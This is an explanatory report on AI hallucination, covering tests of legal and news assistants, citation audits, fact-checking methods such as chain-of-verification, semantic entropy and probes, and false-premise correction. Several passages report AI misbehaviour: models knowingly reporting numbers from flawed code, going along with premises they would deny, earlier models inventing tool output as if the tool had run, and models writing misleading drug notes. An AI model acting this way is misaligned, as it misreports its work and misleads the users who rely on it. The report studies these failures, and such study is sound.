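Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims in spring 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not choose questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and a second Thomson Reuters tool, Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they asked GPT-4 the same questions without retrieval.

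The researchers graded the answers by hand, first for whether they were correct and then, if they were, for whether the citations supported them. Their hallucination rate is the share of answers that failed either test. They also required the cited source to be valid law for the question, so an answer that accurately summarised an overruled case still failed.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's tool on 33 percent. Both did better than GPT-4, so retrieval probably helped, but neither came close to the advertised standard. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17 percent, but this makes it look more reliable than it was. It searched only articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, and it refused or gave no supporting sources for 62 percent of the questions. Almost half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

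The tools displayed the documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could infer why each answer failed. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinated answers that involved each cause. Some answers had several causes.

| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply (wrong court, overruled, etc.) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
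| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI failed mostly because of the documents it retrieved, while Westlaw's tool failed mostly because of how it used them. A stronger language model would therefore probably have helped Westlaw more. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they were more likely to contain a false statement.

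These results are now mainly of historical interest, because LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test and language models have improved a great deal since. The questions were also deliberately hard, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often a lawyer would meet an error in ordinary work. But the test refuted the claim that retrieval had eliminated hallucinations.

### Answers about the news

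The EBU and BBC study is much larger. Twenty-two public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025. The organisers drew the questions from what audiences search for and did not choose them to be difficult. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

The study scores truth and faithfulness separately. It found that 20 percent of answers had a significant problem with factual accuracy, which includes misquotation. It also found that 31 percent had a significant problem with sourcing, meaning that the assistant's sources did not support its claims or that it gave no sources. The study's best-known figure, that 45 percent of answers had at least one significant issue, also counts missing context and opinion presented as fact, so it is not a rate of false answers.

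Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. It had significant sourcing issues in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18 percent. Gemini often credited a claim to the broadcaster asking the question but linked to another site or gave no link. The study suggests that the test's wording may have caused this, since every question began with a request to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. Ordinary users seldom ask for this. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, from 18 to 22 percent of answers.

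The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Among answers to the BBC's own testers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent. The systems may have improved more than these figures show, because the later round used free versions and the earlier one used paid versions of at least three of the assistants. But the later round also had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are hard for assistants.

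The EBU was still relying on these 2025 figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* provides more recent evidence. From mid-July 2026, researchers at the British fact-checking charity put the same 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks. They assessed whether the answers were accurate, consistent and up to date, so the study mainly tests whether answers are true.

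TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* reports that the chatbots were usually right but still made some of the old errors. On 15 September, DeepSeek's chatbot named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. This is the same mistake as naming Francis pope, and it could come from an outdated page or from the model's memory.

In another error, Gemini was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026 and answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that it had taken the total of 14,526 up to 1 August and subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Anyone who checked the two official figures would have found both accurate.

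### The same model with search on and off

OpenAI has published hallucination rates with and without web browsing for gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, in *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*.

| Test | Browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4% | 0.8% |
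| FActScore | 3.7% | 1.0% |

The LongFact tests ask for long answers about concepts or specific things, and FActScore asks for biographies. Without browsing, they measure what the model can recall, while with browsing they measure the whole system, including how well it searches and reads. In both cases, the rate reflects whether claims are true, not whether a linked page supports them. Browsing helped most with biographies, perhaps because a model's training text contains less about most individuals than about general concepts.

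Comparing results from different tests gives a misleading estimate of the effect of browsing. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that 9.6 percent of the claims the faster model gpt-5-main made in replies to real ChatGPT users were incorrect. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web* lists a hallucination rate of 47 percent for the same model, but that is the share of its answers to a set of difficult questions that were wrong.

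Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a set of factual accuracy benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 55.8 percent on questions it had to answer from memory and 77.7 percent on questions it could use search to answer. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* mistakenly treats this gap as evidence that search helps. The questions differ, so the gap may only mean that one set is easier. GPT-5 scored 69.6 percent on another benchmark in the set, which measures whether answers are faithful to a document supplied with the question.

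Search makes a larger difference on harder questions, but far more errors remain. HalluHard, a benchmark described in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, has 950 questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. It mainly tests faithfulness, because it checks whether cited material supports the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 percent of cases without web search and about 30 percent with it. That is a reduction of roughly half, compared with between about a third and three quarters in OpenAI's tests.

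### Real citations that do not support the claim

Research agents run many searches on their own and write a report with references. Some of these systems now rarely invent references like the ones in *Mata v. Avianca*, but they still cite many real sources that don't support their claims. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, includes an audit of 4,863 citations that such agents produced. Only 0.7 percent of the citations were invented, but 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the claim they were attached to, an error that a program would miss if it only checked whether each reference exists.

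The agent using the model GLM-5.1 was an exception, as about 15 percent of its references did not exist. Most of these were clinical trial registration numbers that the model supplied from memory instead of using its search tool.

References can also be real but irrelevant. *BizSage* (2026) compares the citations of a business research agent with those of rival systems. One rival, InternAgent-1.5, invented only five citations, but about 40 percent of its valid ones came from unrelated fields. The agent's developers reported no invented citations among 894 from their own system. Their audit checked whether each cited work existed, whether the citation's details were correct and whether the work was on topic, but not whether it supported the text.

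Other tests check directly whether cited sources support the claims, with mixed results. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two. DRBench measures faithfulness, or how often the cited page supports the claim, on 100 doctoral-level research tasks. Rates ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. DRACO scores citation quality and factual accuracy separately on 100 tasks from real Perplexity users. The best system reached 65 percent on citations and 68 percent on accuracy.

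People make citation errors too. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) cites studies that found errors in about 20 percent of published citations. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 15.9 percent in *OpenBioRQ*, because citation errors can include a wrong year or page number as well as a source that doesn't support the claim. But the human error rate suggests that a perfect record is too high a standard for an AI system.

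Citations protect users only if someone opens them. In a 2026 Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, only 4 percent of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 percent for search engines (The Decoder, *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*). Most citations that don't support their claims will therefore go unnoticed unless the system catches them before it shows the answer.

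## Checking a draft answer before the user sees it

A built-in fact-checker splits a draft answer into claims, looks for evidence on each one and checks whether the evidence supports it. The system then rewrites any doubtful claim, shows it with a warning or leaves it out.

Suppose a draft says of New York's Museum of Modern Art, "It opened in 1929 and charges no admission." The first claim is true and the second is false, so the checker has to separate them. It also has to replace "It" with the museum's name, because a search for "It opened in 1929" wouldn't show which museum is meant. Language models do both well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the answer, and 13 were unclear without the surrounding text.

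*CREDENCE* (2026) notes that splitting a text too finely can harm fact-checking. For example, "This drug is safe for adults who do not take warfarin" should not become "This drug is safe for adults". Some checkers also discard claims they class as irrelevant, so any errors in those claims reach the user unchecked. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics of one such checker, SAFE, argue that it discards many claims it could have verified.

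### Asking the model about its own draft

In *chain-of-verification*, the model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions and revises the draft to match. The method uses no outside evidence. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a list of politicians born in New York. ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in its list but correctly answered "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

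The method works because models answer single questions more accurately than they write long answers. On list questions like this one, about 17 percent of the names the model Llama 65B gave were right, but it answered about 70 percent of the follow-up questions correctly.

The model should answer the follow-up questions without the draft in its input, because seeing a mistake in the draft makes it more likely to repeat that mistake in the check. The researchers tested this on biographies, using an automatic measure of how many facts a reference source supports.

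| Method | Supported facts | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 55.9% | 16.6 |
| Check with the draft in the input | 60.8% | 12.8 |
| Check without the draft | 63.7% | 11.7 |
| Check without the draft, then a separate comparison step | 71.4% | 12.3 |

By these figures, the last version cut unsupported facts from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported facts fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8. The loss of correct information was greater on the list questions, where the best version removed 77 percent of the wrong names but also 36 percent of the right ones.

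Open questions such as "Where was she born?" work better for checking a draft than yes/no questions such as "Was she born in New York?", because ChatGPT tended to agree with the fact in a yes/no question whether or not it was right. This resembles sycophancy, except that the model is agreeing with a draft instead of a user.

Llama 65B is much weaker than current models, so the gains may be different today. But even with a better model, the method checks the model's memory against the same memory. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that this can confirm a wrong answer. For example, a model whose training ended before Pope Francis died would name him as the current pope in both the draft and the check.

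In *MARCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the checker documents to work from. One copy of a model answers the user from retrieved documents, and a second turns each claim in the answer into a question. A third copy, the checker, answers these questions from the documents alone, without seeing the draft. The researchers compare the checker's answers with the draft's claims and train the model with a reward of 0 if every claim matches and −1 if any differs. They report that this made an 8-billion-parameter model competitive with leading closed models on several hallucination tests. However, the reward measures agreement between copies of one model, so it doesn't penalise a misreading that the copies share.

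### Searching for evidence

Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) in 2024 to score long answers. It searches Google up to five times for each claim. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *EAVer* that a single claim can require 13 calls to a language model or search engine.

They compared SAFE with several later checkers. VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could settle, FIRE keeps searching until it can reach a verdict, and VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and then judges all the claims together. Their own checker, EAVer, groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only when its confidence about a group is low, and reuses what it finds. The table shows how many searches each checker used per answer and the share of unsupported claims it marked as supported on FaStFact-Bench, a set of answers labelled by people.

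| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 66% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36% |
| EAVer (8 billion parameters) | 3.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42% |

The checkers that searched most did not catch the most errors, and even the best checker missed more than a third of them. Claude Opus 4.8 did fairly well from memory on this test, but it accepted 69 percent of unsupported claims on the study's other test, so a strong model can't simply replace searching.

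EAVer's rule of searching only when unsure barely reduced its accuracy. Without the rule, searches on FaStFact-Bench rose from 4.1 to 7.7 per answer, while the share of missed errors stayed at 36 percent. However, EAVer's confidence only partly matched its accuracy. On the other test, it judged 85 percent of high-confidence claims correctly, 67 percent of medium-confidence ones and 80 percent of low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that half-familiar claims lead to vague searches. For example, a search on whether Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both 1921, the year of his prize, and 1922, when he received it.

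These figures leave out false alarms, which can be just as important. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI agents. SAFE judged 55.9 percent correctly, while the researchers' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, judged 83.4 percent correctly using the same underlying model. DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report for context, finds relevant documents and looks in each one for answers to detailed questions.

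According to the published figures, SAFE caught roughly 80 percent of the unsupported claims and DeepFact-Eval slightly fewer, but SAFE wrongly flagged 59 percent of the supported claims, compared with 12 percent for DeepFact-Eval. SAFE relies on the short extracts shown in search results, which seldom contain the evidence for a scientific claim. Checkers like it often class a claim as unsupported when their search fails.

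SAFE accepted most of the errors in one study and rejected most of the supported claims in the other. A checker's error rates on one kind of text are therefore a poor guide to its performance on another.

People also find this work hard. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to judge claims from their own fields. On a hidden set of test claims, most of them with planted errors, the specialists were right 60.8 percent of the time. This rose to 90.9 percent after they reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger AI checkers.

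### Measuring disagreement between answers

*Semantic entropy* needs no documents. The system puts the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. As *HalluScan* (2026) explains, a second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one answer. If $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

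$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$$

Suppose a model answers the question about Adam Kalai's birthday ten times. It says 3 July five times, 15 June three times and 1 January twice. With natural logarithms,

$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

Ten different dates would give $\ln 10$, about 2.30, and ten identical dates would give 0. A system that flags everything above 0.5 would therefore flag the birthday.

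Now suppose the model names Francis as the current pope in all ten answers. There is only one group, with $p(c) = 1$, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is 0, as it would be for ten correct answers. Semantic entropy detects guessing, so it misses an error that the model repeats consistently, whether the error comes from its training text or from an outdated page in its input. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) therefore presents semantic entropy as a test for *confabulations*, the made-up statements that are only one kind of hallucination.

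Long answers make this problem worse. Once a draft has mentioned the Yankee Museum, the model may describe the museum's collection in much the same way each time. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured this in four small open models. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim had 28 to 34 percent lower semantic entropy than the first in a run, and they were nearly four times as common.

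Producing ten answers also takes about ten times as much computing as producing one. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) proposes estimating the entropy from the model's internal activity during a single answer, which takes much less computing but is less accurate than the most compute-intensive methods.

### Reading the model's internal activity

For each token, a model computes long lists of numbers at successive layers. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, $h$, and estimates the probability that the token belongs to a hallucination:

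$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from labelled examples. The probe runs while the model writes, so it adds almost no delay.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations. The table shows how many the probes caught in answers by Llama-3.3-70B, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 percent of the correct items. The stronger probe also adjusts the language model slightly, which can change what the model writes.

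| Test | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | Stronger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 39% | 65% | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 26% | 65% | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 55% | 86% | 95% |

To label the long answers, the researchers had a Claude model check each name, date and citation by web search. In a test with 904 planted errors, this method caught 81 percent of them and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the unchanged items. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes and successes may therefore be due to wrong labels.

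Probes of this kind can miss false connections between real things, such as when a draft credits a museum to a real architect who didn't design it. Like the abstention methods described earlier, they also block correct answers. When Obeso and colleagues used a probe to stop doubtful answers, they lost about half of the correct answers in order to reduce hallucinations meaningfully. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for commercial use.

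### Testing an answer against a written policy

If an organisation has written rules, a program can test the draft against them. The simplest checks compare values. A shop's checker might reject a draft that gives a refund period other than 30 days, and a hospital's might reject one that gives a dose outside the range in the hospital's tables.

Checking a draft against a policy with conditions takes more work. Suppose an airline gives a discount to passengers travelling to a funeral, but only if they apply before they fly. The developer writes this policy as a logical rule. If the draft includes "You can fly now and apply afterwards", a language model translates that sentence into the same logical terms, and a program finds that it contradicts the rule. The system can then correct the draft and show the user the relevant part of the policy.

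The program always gives the same verdict for the same translated claim, unlike a language model. But the translation can be wrong. If the draft says "apply after you book" and the model translates this as "apply after you fly", the program will reject a correct answer. It will also approve an outdated answer if the policy's rule is outdated, and it will miss any error that no rule covers. The method is therefore well suited to questions about a company's own terms and prices, but nearly useless for most of what people ask a general chatbot.

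### How many of the warnings are right

Suppose a draft has 20 claims, 2 of them false. That is close to the 9.6 percent of incorrect claims that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-main. The checker catches 80 percent of false claims and flags 10 percent of true ones, which is slightly better than DeepFact-Eval did on research reports. On average, it raises

$$2 \times 0.8 + 18 \times 0.1 = 1.6 + 1.8 = 3.4$$

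flags, of which 1.6 are real errors. More than half of its warnings are false alarms, even though it judges 89 percent of the claims correctly.

If the system deletes every flagged claim, it loses slightly more true claims than false ones. The answer is still more reliable, because the share of false claims falls from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent (on average, 0.4 of the remaining 16.6 claims). If the system shows warnings instead, the user has to work out which warnings to believe.

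The value of a warning depends heavily on how often the writer is wrong. The next table uses the same checker throughout.

| False claims per 100 | Flags per 100 claims | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 89% |
| 10 | 17 | 47% |
| 1 | 10.7 | 7% |

The last row uses roughly the error rate OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking with browsing. At that rate, more than nine in ten warnings would be wrong, and users would probably learn to ignore them. As models improve, their checkers therefore need much lower false-alarm rates to stay useful.

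One way to reduce false alarms is to send each flagged claim to a second checker and keep only the flags both agree on. If the second checker is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the 20-claim draft has 1.28 correct flags and 0.18 false ones. About 88 percent of the flags are right, but the two checkers together catch only 64 percent of the errors.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

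Different models' mistakes are seldom independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. This happens more often with more accurate models and with models that share a developer or basic design.

A model is also more likely to accept a wrong answer if it wrote the answer itself. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. The bias remained after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was in general and how convincing each model's errors were. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found a similar bias towards models from the same family, and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family.

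Errors are harder for a checker to catch when a stronger model writes the draft. According to *Variation in Verification* (2025), weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to spot, while a strong model can make an early mistake, reason consistently from it, and reach a well-structured wrong answer.

Shared mistakes limit what extra checkers can achieve. If one false claim in ten looks true to every available checker, an average of 0.2 of the 2 false claims in the draft will survive, however many checks the system runs. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation between two checks on the writer's own errors. Further checks are a cheap way to improve reliability if the correlation is low, but if it is high, the money is better spent on a different model family or source of evidence. The source matters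 because even two unrelated models could wrongly confirm that Francis is still pope if both find the same outdated profile of him.

*Apodex 1.1* (2026), a report on a system of cooperating AI agents, describes checkers that don't receive the writer's full working. The developers also give these checkers narrow questions, because a checker that redoes the whole task can introduce its own mistakes.

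A human reviewer doesn't always correct an AI checker's mistakes. In the DeepFact study, the specialist and the AI checker were both wrong at first in 11 percent of cases, and the specialist did not reach the right answer in any of them.

### Delay and cost

Chatbots usually display text while the model is still producing it, so a checker that needs the complete draft must either delay the answer or correct text the user has already read.

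Thorough checking is also expensive. DeepFact-Eval costs about $1.16 per claim, or about $23 for a draft with 20 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten lowers this to $0.21, or about $4 per draft, but reduces accuracy from 83.4 to 76.3 percent. The expense could be worthwhile for a medical report, but hardly for a question about a film.

The system could do fewer searches by running a probe on every answer and searching only for the claims the probe flags. With the error rates in the 20-claim example, it would check an average of 3.4 claims instead of 20. The searches could show that many of the flagged claims are correct, but they would not catch the errors that the probe missed.

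### The objection that checks are only patches

LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes such measures as patches. It argues that companies build the most capable system they can and only then add fact-checking, confidence scores, human review and filters. LawZero accepts that these "help", but says they don't change the model's fundamental behaviour, because its training still favours answers that sound right. It is developing an alternative called Scientist AI, which is meant to weigh each claim by its source and evidence and is not rewarded for pleasing users.

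LawZero is right that a checker that only edits the output leaves the model just as likely to invent another museum in the next conversation. The errors that get through also sound as confident as the rest of the answer. But users see the answer only after it has been checked, so fewer errors reach them. In the 20-claim example, deleting the flagged claims reduces the average number of false claims from 2 to 0.4. A second checker that caught half of the rest would reduce it to 0.2.

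A checker's verdicts can also be used to train the model that writes the answers, as in MARCH. LawZero's article gives no error rates for Scientist AI that would allow a comparison. Even a model designed to be accurate from the start would probably make some mistakes, and a checker could catch some of them.

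## Correcting false premises in a user's question

A checker that tests a draft answer claim by claim can miss an error in the user's question. Suppose a student asks, "Why is helium the most abundant element in the universe?" The question has a *false premise*, an untrue assumption, because hydrogen is the most abundant element. A model that accepts the premise might reply that the Big Bang produced huge amounts of helium, that stars make more of it, and that its nucleus is very stable. All three statements are true, so a checker could approve them, and the student would still believe that helium is more abundant than hydrogen.

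A better reply would be "Hydrogen is the most abundant element, and helium is second. Most helium formed in the first few minutes after the Big Bang, and it makes up about a quarter of the mass of ordinary matter." This corrects the mistake and still explains why helium is so common, which is probably what the student wanted to know.

### From the question to the correction

The system has to find a false premise before it can correct it. One way is to ask what must be true for any direct answer to be right. For example, if a user asks "Why is helium the most abundant element?", every answer that begins "Because..." depends on helium being the most abundant element.

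Some questions contain several assumptions. When Osler asked Claude how to retrieve the inheritance her mother was hiding in a Swiss vault, she assumed that there was an inheritance, that it was in Switzerland, that her mother was hiding it, and that Osler had a right to it. Any of these could be false while the others were true.

The system then tests each assumption, preferably without the user's wording. A search for "why is helium the most abundant element" will favour pages about helium, while "most abundant element in the universe" will find the answer. A query that repeats the user's mistake can mislead the system, as happened when the legal research tool matched an invented judge to a real case. Borrowing from chain-of-verification, in which a model questions its own draft, the system can also ask a fresh copy of the model "Which element is the most abundant?" and compare the answer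 with the user's version. Each assumption requires an extra model call or search.

Not every error is worth a correction. If someone asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, "published in 1819", the answer is Mary Shelley, even though the novel appeared in 1818. The system can put the date right in passing or leave it alone. As a rough rule, it should raise a premise when

$$pH > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the premise is false, $H$ is the harm if the user acts on an answer that accepts it, and $c$ is the cost of raising it, mostly in delay and annoyance. If a user says that her husband likes spicy food and asks for a recipe, $p$ and $H$ are both small. If a user mentions the dose of a drug that he is about to give a child, $H$ is so large that even a small chance of error justifies a check. A system has only rough estimates of these quantities, but the rule explains why it shouldn't treat every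 claim with the same suspicion.

The last step is to answer the question the user needed to ask. A reply that stops at "That is incorrect" leaves the student without an explanation. The student may also have half-remembered a true fact, such as that helium is the most abundant noble gas, and mentioning it would show where the mistake came from.

### Why a model can know a fact and still accept its denial

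The same model may answer "hydrogen" when asked which element is most abundant and, in another conversation, answer "Why is helium the most abundant element?" with an explanation. After the direct question, the most likely next word is the name of an element, so the model has to use the fact. Most "why" questions in the training text are followed by an explanation, so the most likely next words after the second question begin one, and the model can write all of it without needing the word "hydrogen".

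Training on human preferences can strengthen a model's tendency to accept false premises, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will probably prefer an answer that goes along with it.

Sometimes the model notices the problem and carries on anyway. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models data with a few flawed entries. In some cases, the models also received existing code that handled those entries badly, for example by counting broken measurements as zero. Someone who asks for the average assumes that the code is sound. In the most common failure, the model noticed the questionable logic but still reported the resulting number.

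Anthropic suggests that a model may do this because it focuses too narrowly on its task, or because changing course would be inconvenient. Opus 4.8 was the first Claude model to report no false numbers in this test, although Anthropic calls it a simple "toy" evaluation. This result means that a model that detects more false premises will not necessarily correct more of them, so training has to reward correction as well as detection.

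### How Anthropic measures false-premise errors

Anthropic's main test compares a model's answer to a direct question about whether something exists with its answer to an indirect question that assumes it does. The questions are about made-up concepts, theories and research. For an invented "Brennick effect", the direct question would be "Does the Brennick effect exist?" and the indirect one "How is the Brennick effect typically applied?" There are four possible results.

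| Direct question | Indirect question | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the premise | Rejects the premise | The model corrects the user consistently |
| Rejects the premise | Accepts the premise | The model goes along with something it would otherwise deny |
| Accepts the premise | Accepts the premise | The model treats the invention as real |
| Accepts the premise | Rejects the premise | The model is inconsistent, but corrects the user when it matters |

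Anthropic calls the second result "dishonest", because the model is "saying what the user seems to want rather than what it believes". That may be too strong, because people seldom ask whether something exists unless they doubt it. The direct question therefore hints that the answer is "no", and a model may give that answer because of the hint rather than anything it knows.

Both Opus models tested in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had honesty rates above 96 percent. The test could no longer distinguish between good models, so Anthropic used a much harder version in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows how much difference the harder version made.

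| Model | Earlier test | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | – | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 96% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 77.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | higher than Mythos Preview |

Opus 4.6's honesty rate dropped by about 20 points even though the model had not changed. The rate therefore depends heavily on how convincing the invented concepts are, and none of these figures estimates how often Claude corrects users in ordinary conversations.

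The 80.0 percent for Mythos Preview comes from a chart that Anthropic captioned "Dishonesty rate". The caption is almost certainly a mistake, as a post on the forum LessWrong, *Is Claude Mythos the most dishonest*, suggested. Anthropic's own text describes Mythos Preview as the model most likely to push back on false premises, and an independent summary of the card, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, also treats the figures in the chart as honesty rates.

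The 77.2 percent for Opus 4.7 is less reliable. It comes from a news article, *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), which attributes it to the model's system card. The article does not report every figure accurately, since it describes scores of about 90 percent for *avoiding* hallucinations as "hallucination rates around 90 percent". But the number is consistent with Anthropic's later statement that Opus 4.8 had the highest score, ahead of Mythos Preview.

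Even if every figure is correct, the differences between the top models may mean little. With 500 questions, a model with a true rate of 80 percent would typically score up to 1.8 points higher or lower by chance. A gap of 2.8 points between two models could easily be due to chance.

In the card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic defines the honesty rate as the share of premises that the model rejects in both versions. If the same definition applies to Mythos Preview, the remaining 20 percent is not the rate at which the model knowingly went along with a false premise, because it includes ordinary hallucinations, in which the model treated the invention as real both times. A model could also get a perfect score by denying that anything obscure exists. To rule this out, a tester would need to include real but little-known concepts and count how many the model wrongly rejects.

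The helium question also differs from these because it makes a false claim about something real, so the model has to recall the right fact. With an invented effect, the model has to recognise that it has no record of the effect. The card for Opus 4.8 adds a second test that is closer to the helium case. The user gives the model a difficult mathematics or science problem and proposes a wrong answer. In a neutral version the user only proposes the answer, and in an adversarial version the user also presses the model to accept it. Opus 4.8 reached the right answer more often than earlier Opus and Sonnet models, but less often than Mythos Preview.

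A model's accuracy after a user's wrong suggestion depends on both its resistance to the suggestion and its skill at solving problems. Suppose one model solves 70 percent of the problems without a suggestion and 63 percent after a wrong one, while another solves 60 percent either way. The first model scores higher after the suggestion, even though it was the only one misled. The drop from a model's accuracy without a suggestion would be a better measure of how well it handles the false premise.

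Anthropic kept a section on false premises in its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, list no separate section on false premises among their honesty tests, which makes it harder to track progress in the newest Claude models.

### Premises about the conversation itself

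A user who writes "Summarise the attached contract" but forgets to attach it has also made a request with a false premise, as has a user who refers to an earlier conversation that never took place. These premises are the easiest to test because the model can check them using only its input.

Anthropic uses two sets of 500 prompts to test whether a model corrects false premises. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tool to do so. In the other, the user refers to material that is missing, such as an attachment. The right response is to point out what is missing and, where possible, suggest what the user could do instead.

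According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview did this for 84.8 percent of the prompts about missing tools and 93.8 percent of those about missing material. The article on Opus 4.7 reports rates of 89.5 and 91.8 percent for that model. Opus 4.6 did so for 26.0 percent of the prompts about missing tools, but the comparison is unfair because Anthropic had selected prompts on which Opus 4.6 tended to fail. Earlier Claude models often invented a tool's output as if the tool had run.

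Mythos Preview therefore invented something for about 31 of the 500 prompts with missing material. Search or better memory would not have prevented these errors, because the model already had all the relevant evidence. The chat software could prevent some of them. It records whether the user attached a file, so it could add a line to the model's input stating that there is no attachment.

### Illogical requests about medicines

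False premises about medicines can cause harm. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested five language models with requests that treated two names for the same drug as two different drugs. One request claimed that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead. Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen (paracetamol in Britain), so anyone who followed the note would keep taking the drug they were trying to avoid.

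The researchers chose drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the results. The GPT models wrote the misleading text every time. One of Meta's Llama models complied least often, at 42 percent.

It helped to tell the model in the prompt that it could refuse and that it should recall the relevant facts before answering. With both instructions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 94 percent of cases. One of the Llama models sometimes refused without a proper explanation, which protects the reader of the note but doesn't teach the user that the two drugs are the same. The improvement from recalling the facts supports the explanation above that a model can have a fact available and not use it unless something in the input prompts it to.

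The researchers also fine-tuned two of the smaller models by training them further on a limited set of illogical requests paired with suitable refusals. These models then refused almost all such requests, and their scores on general and biomedical benchmarks stayed about the same.

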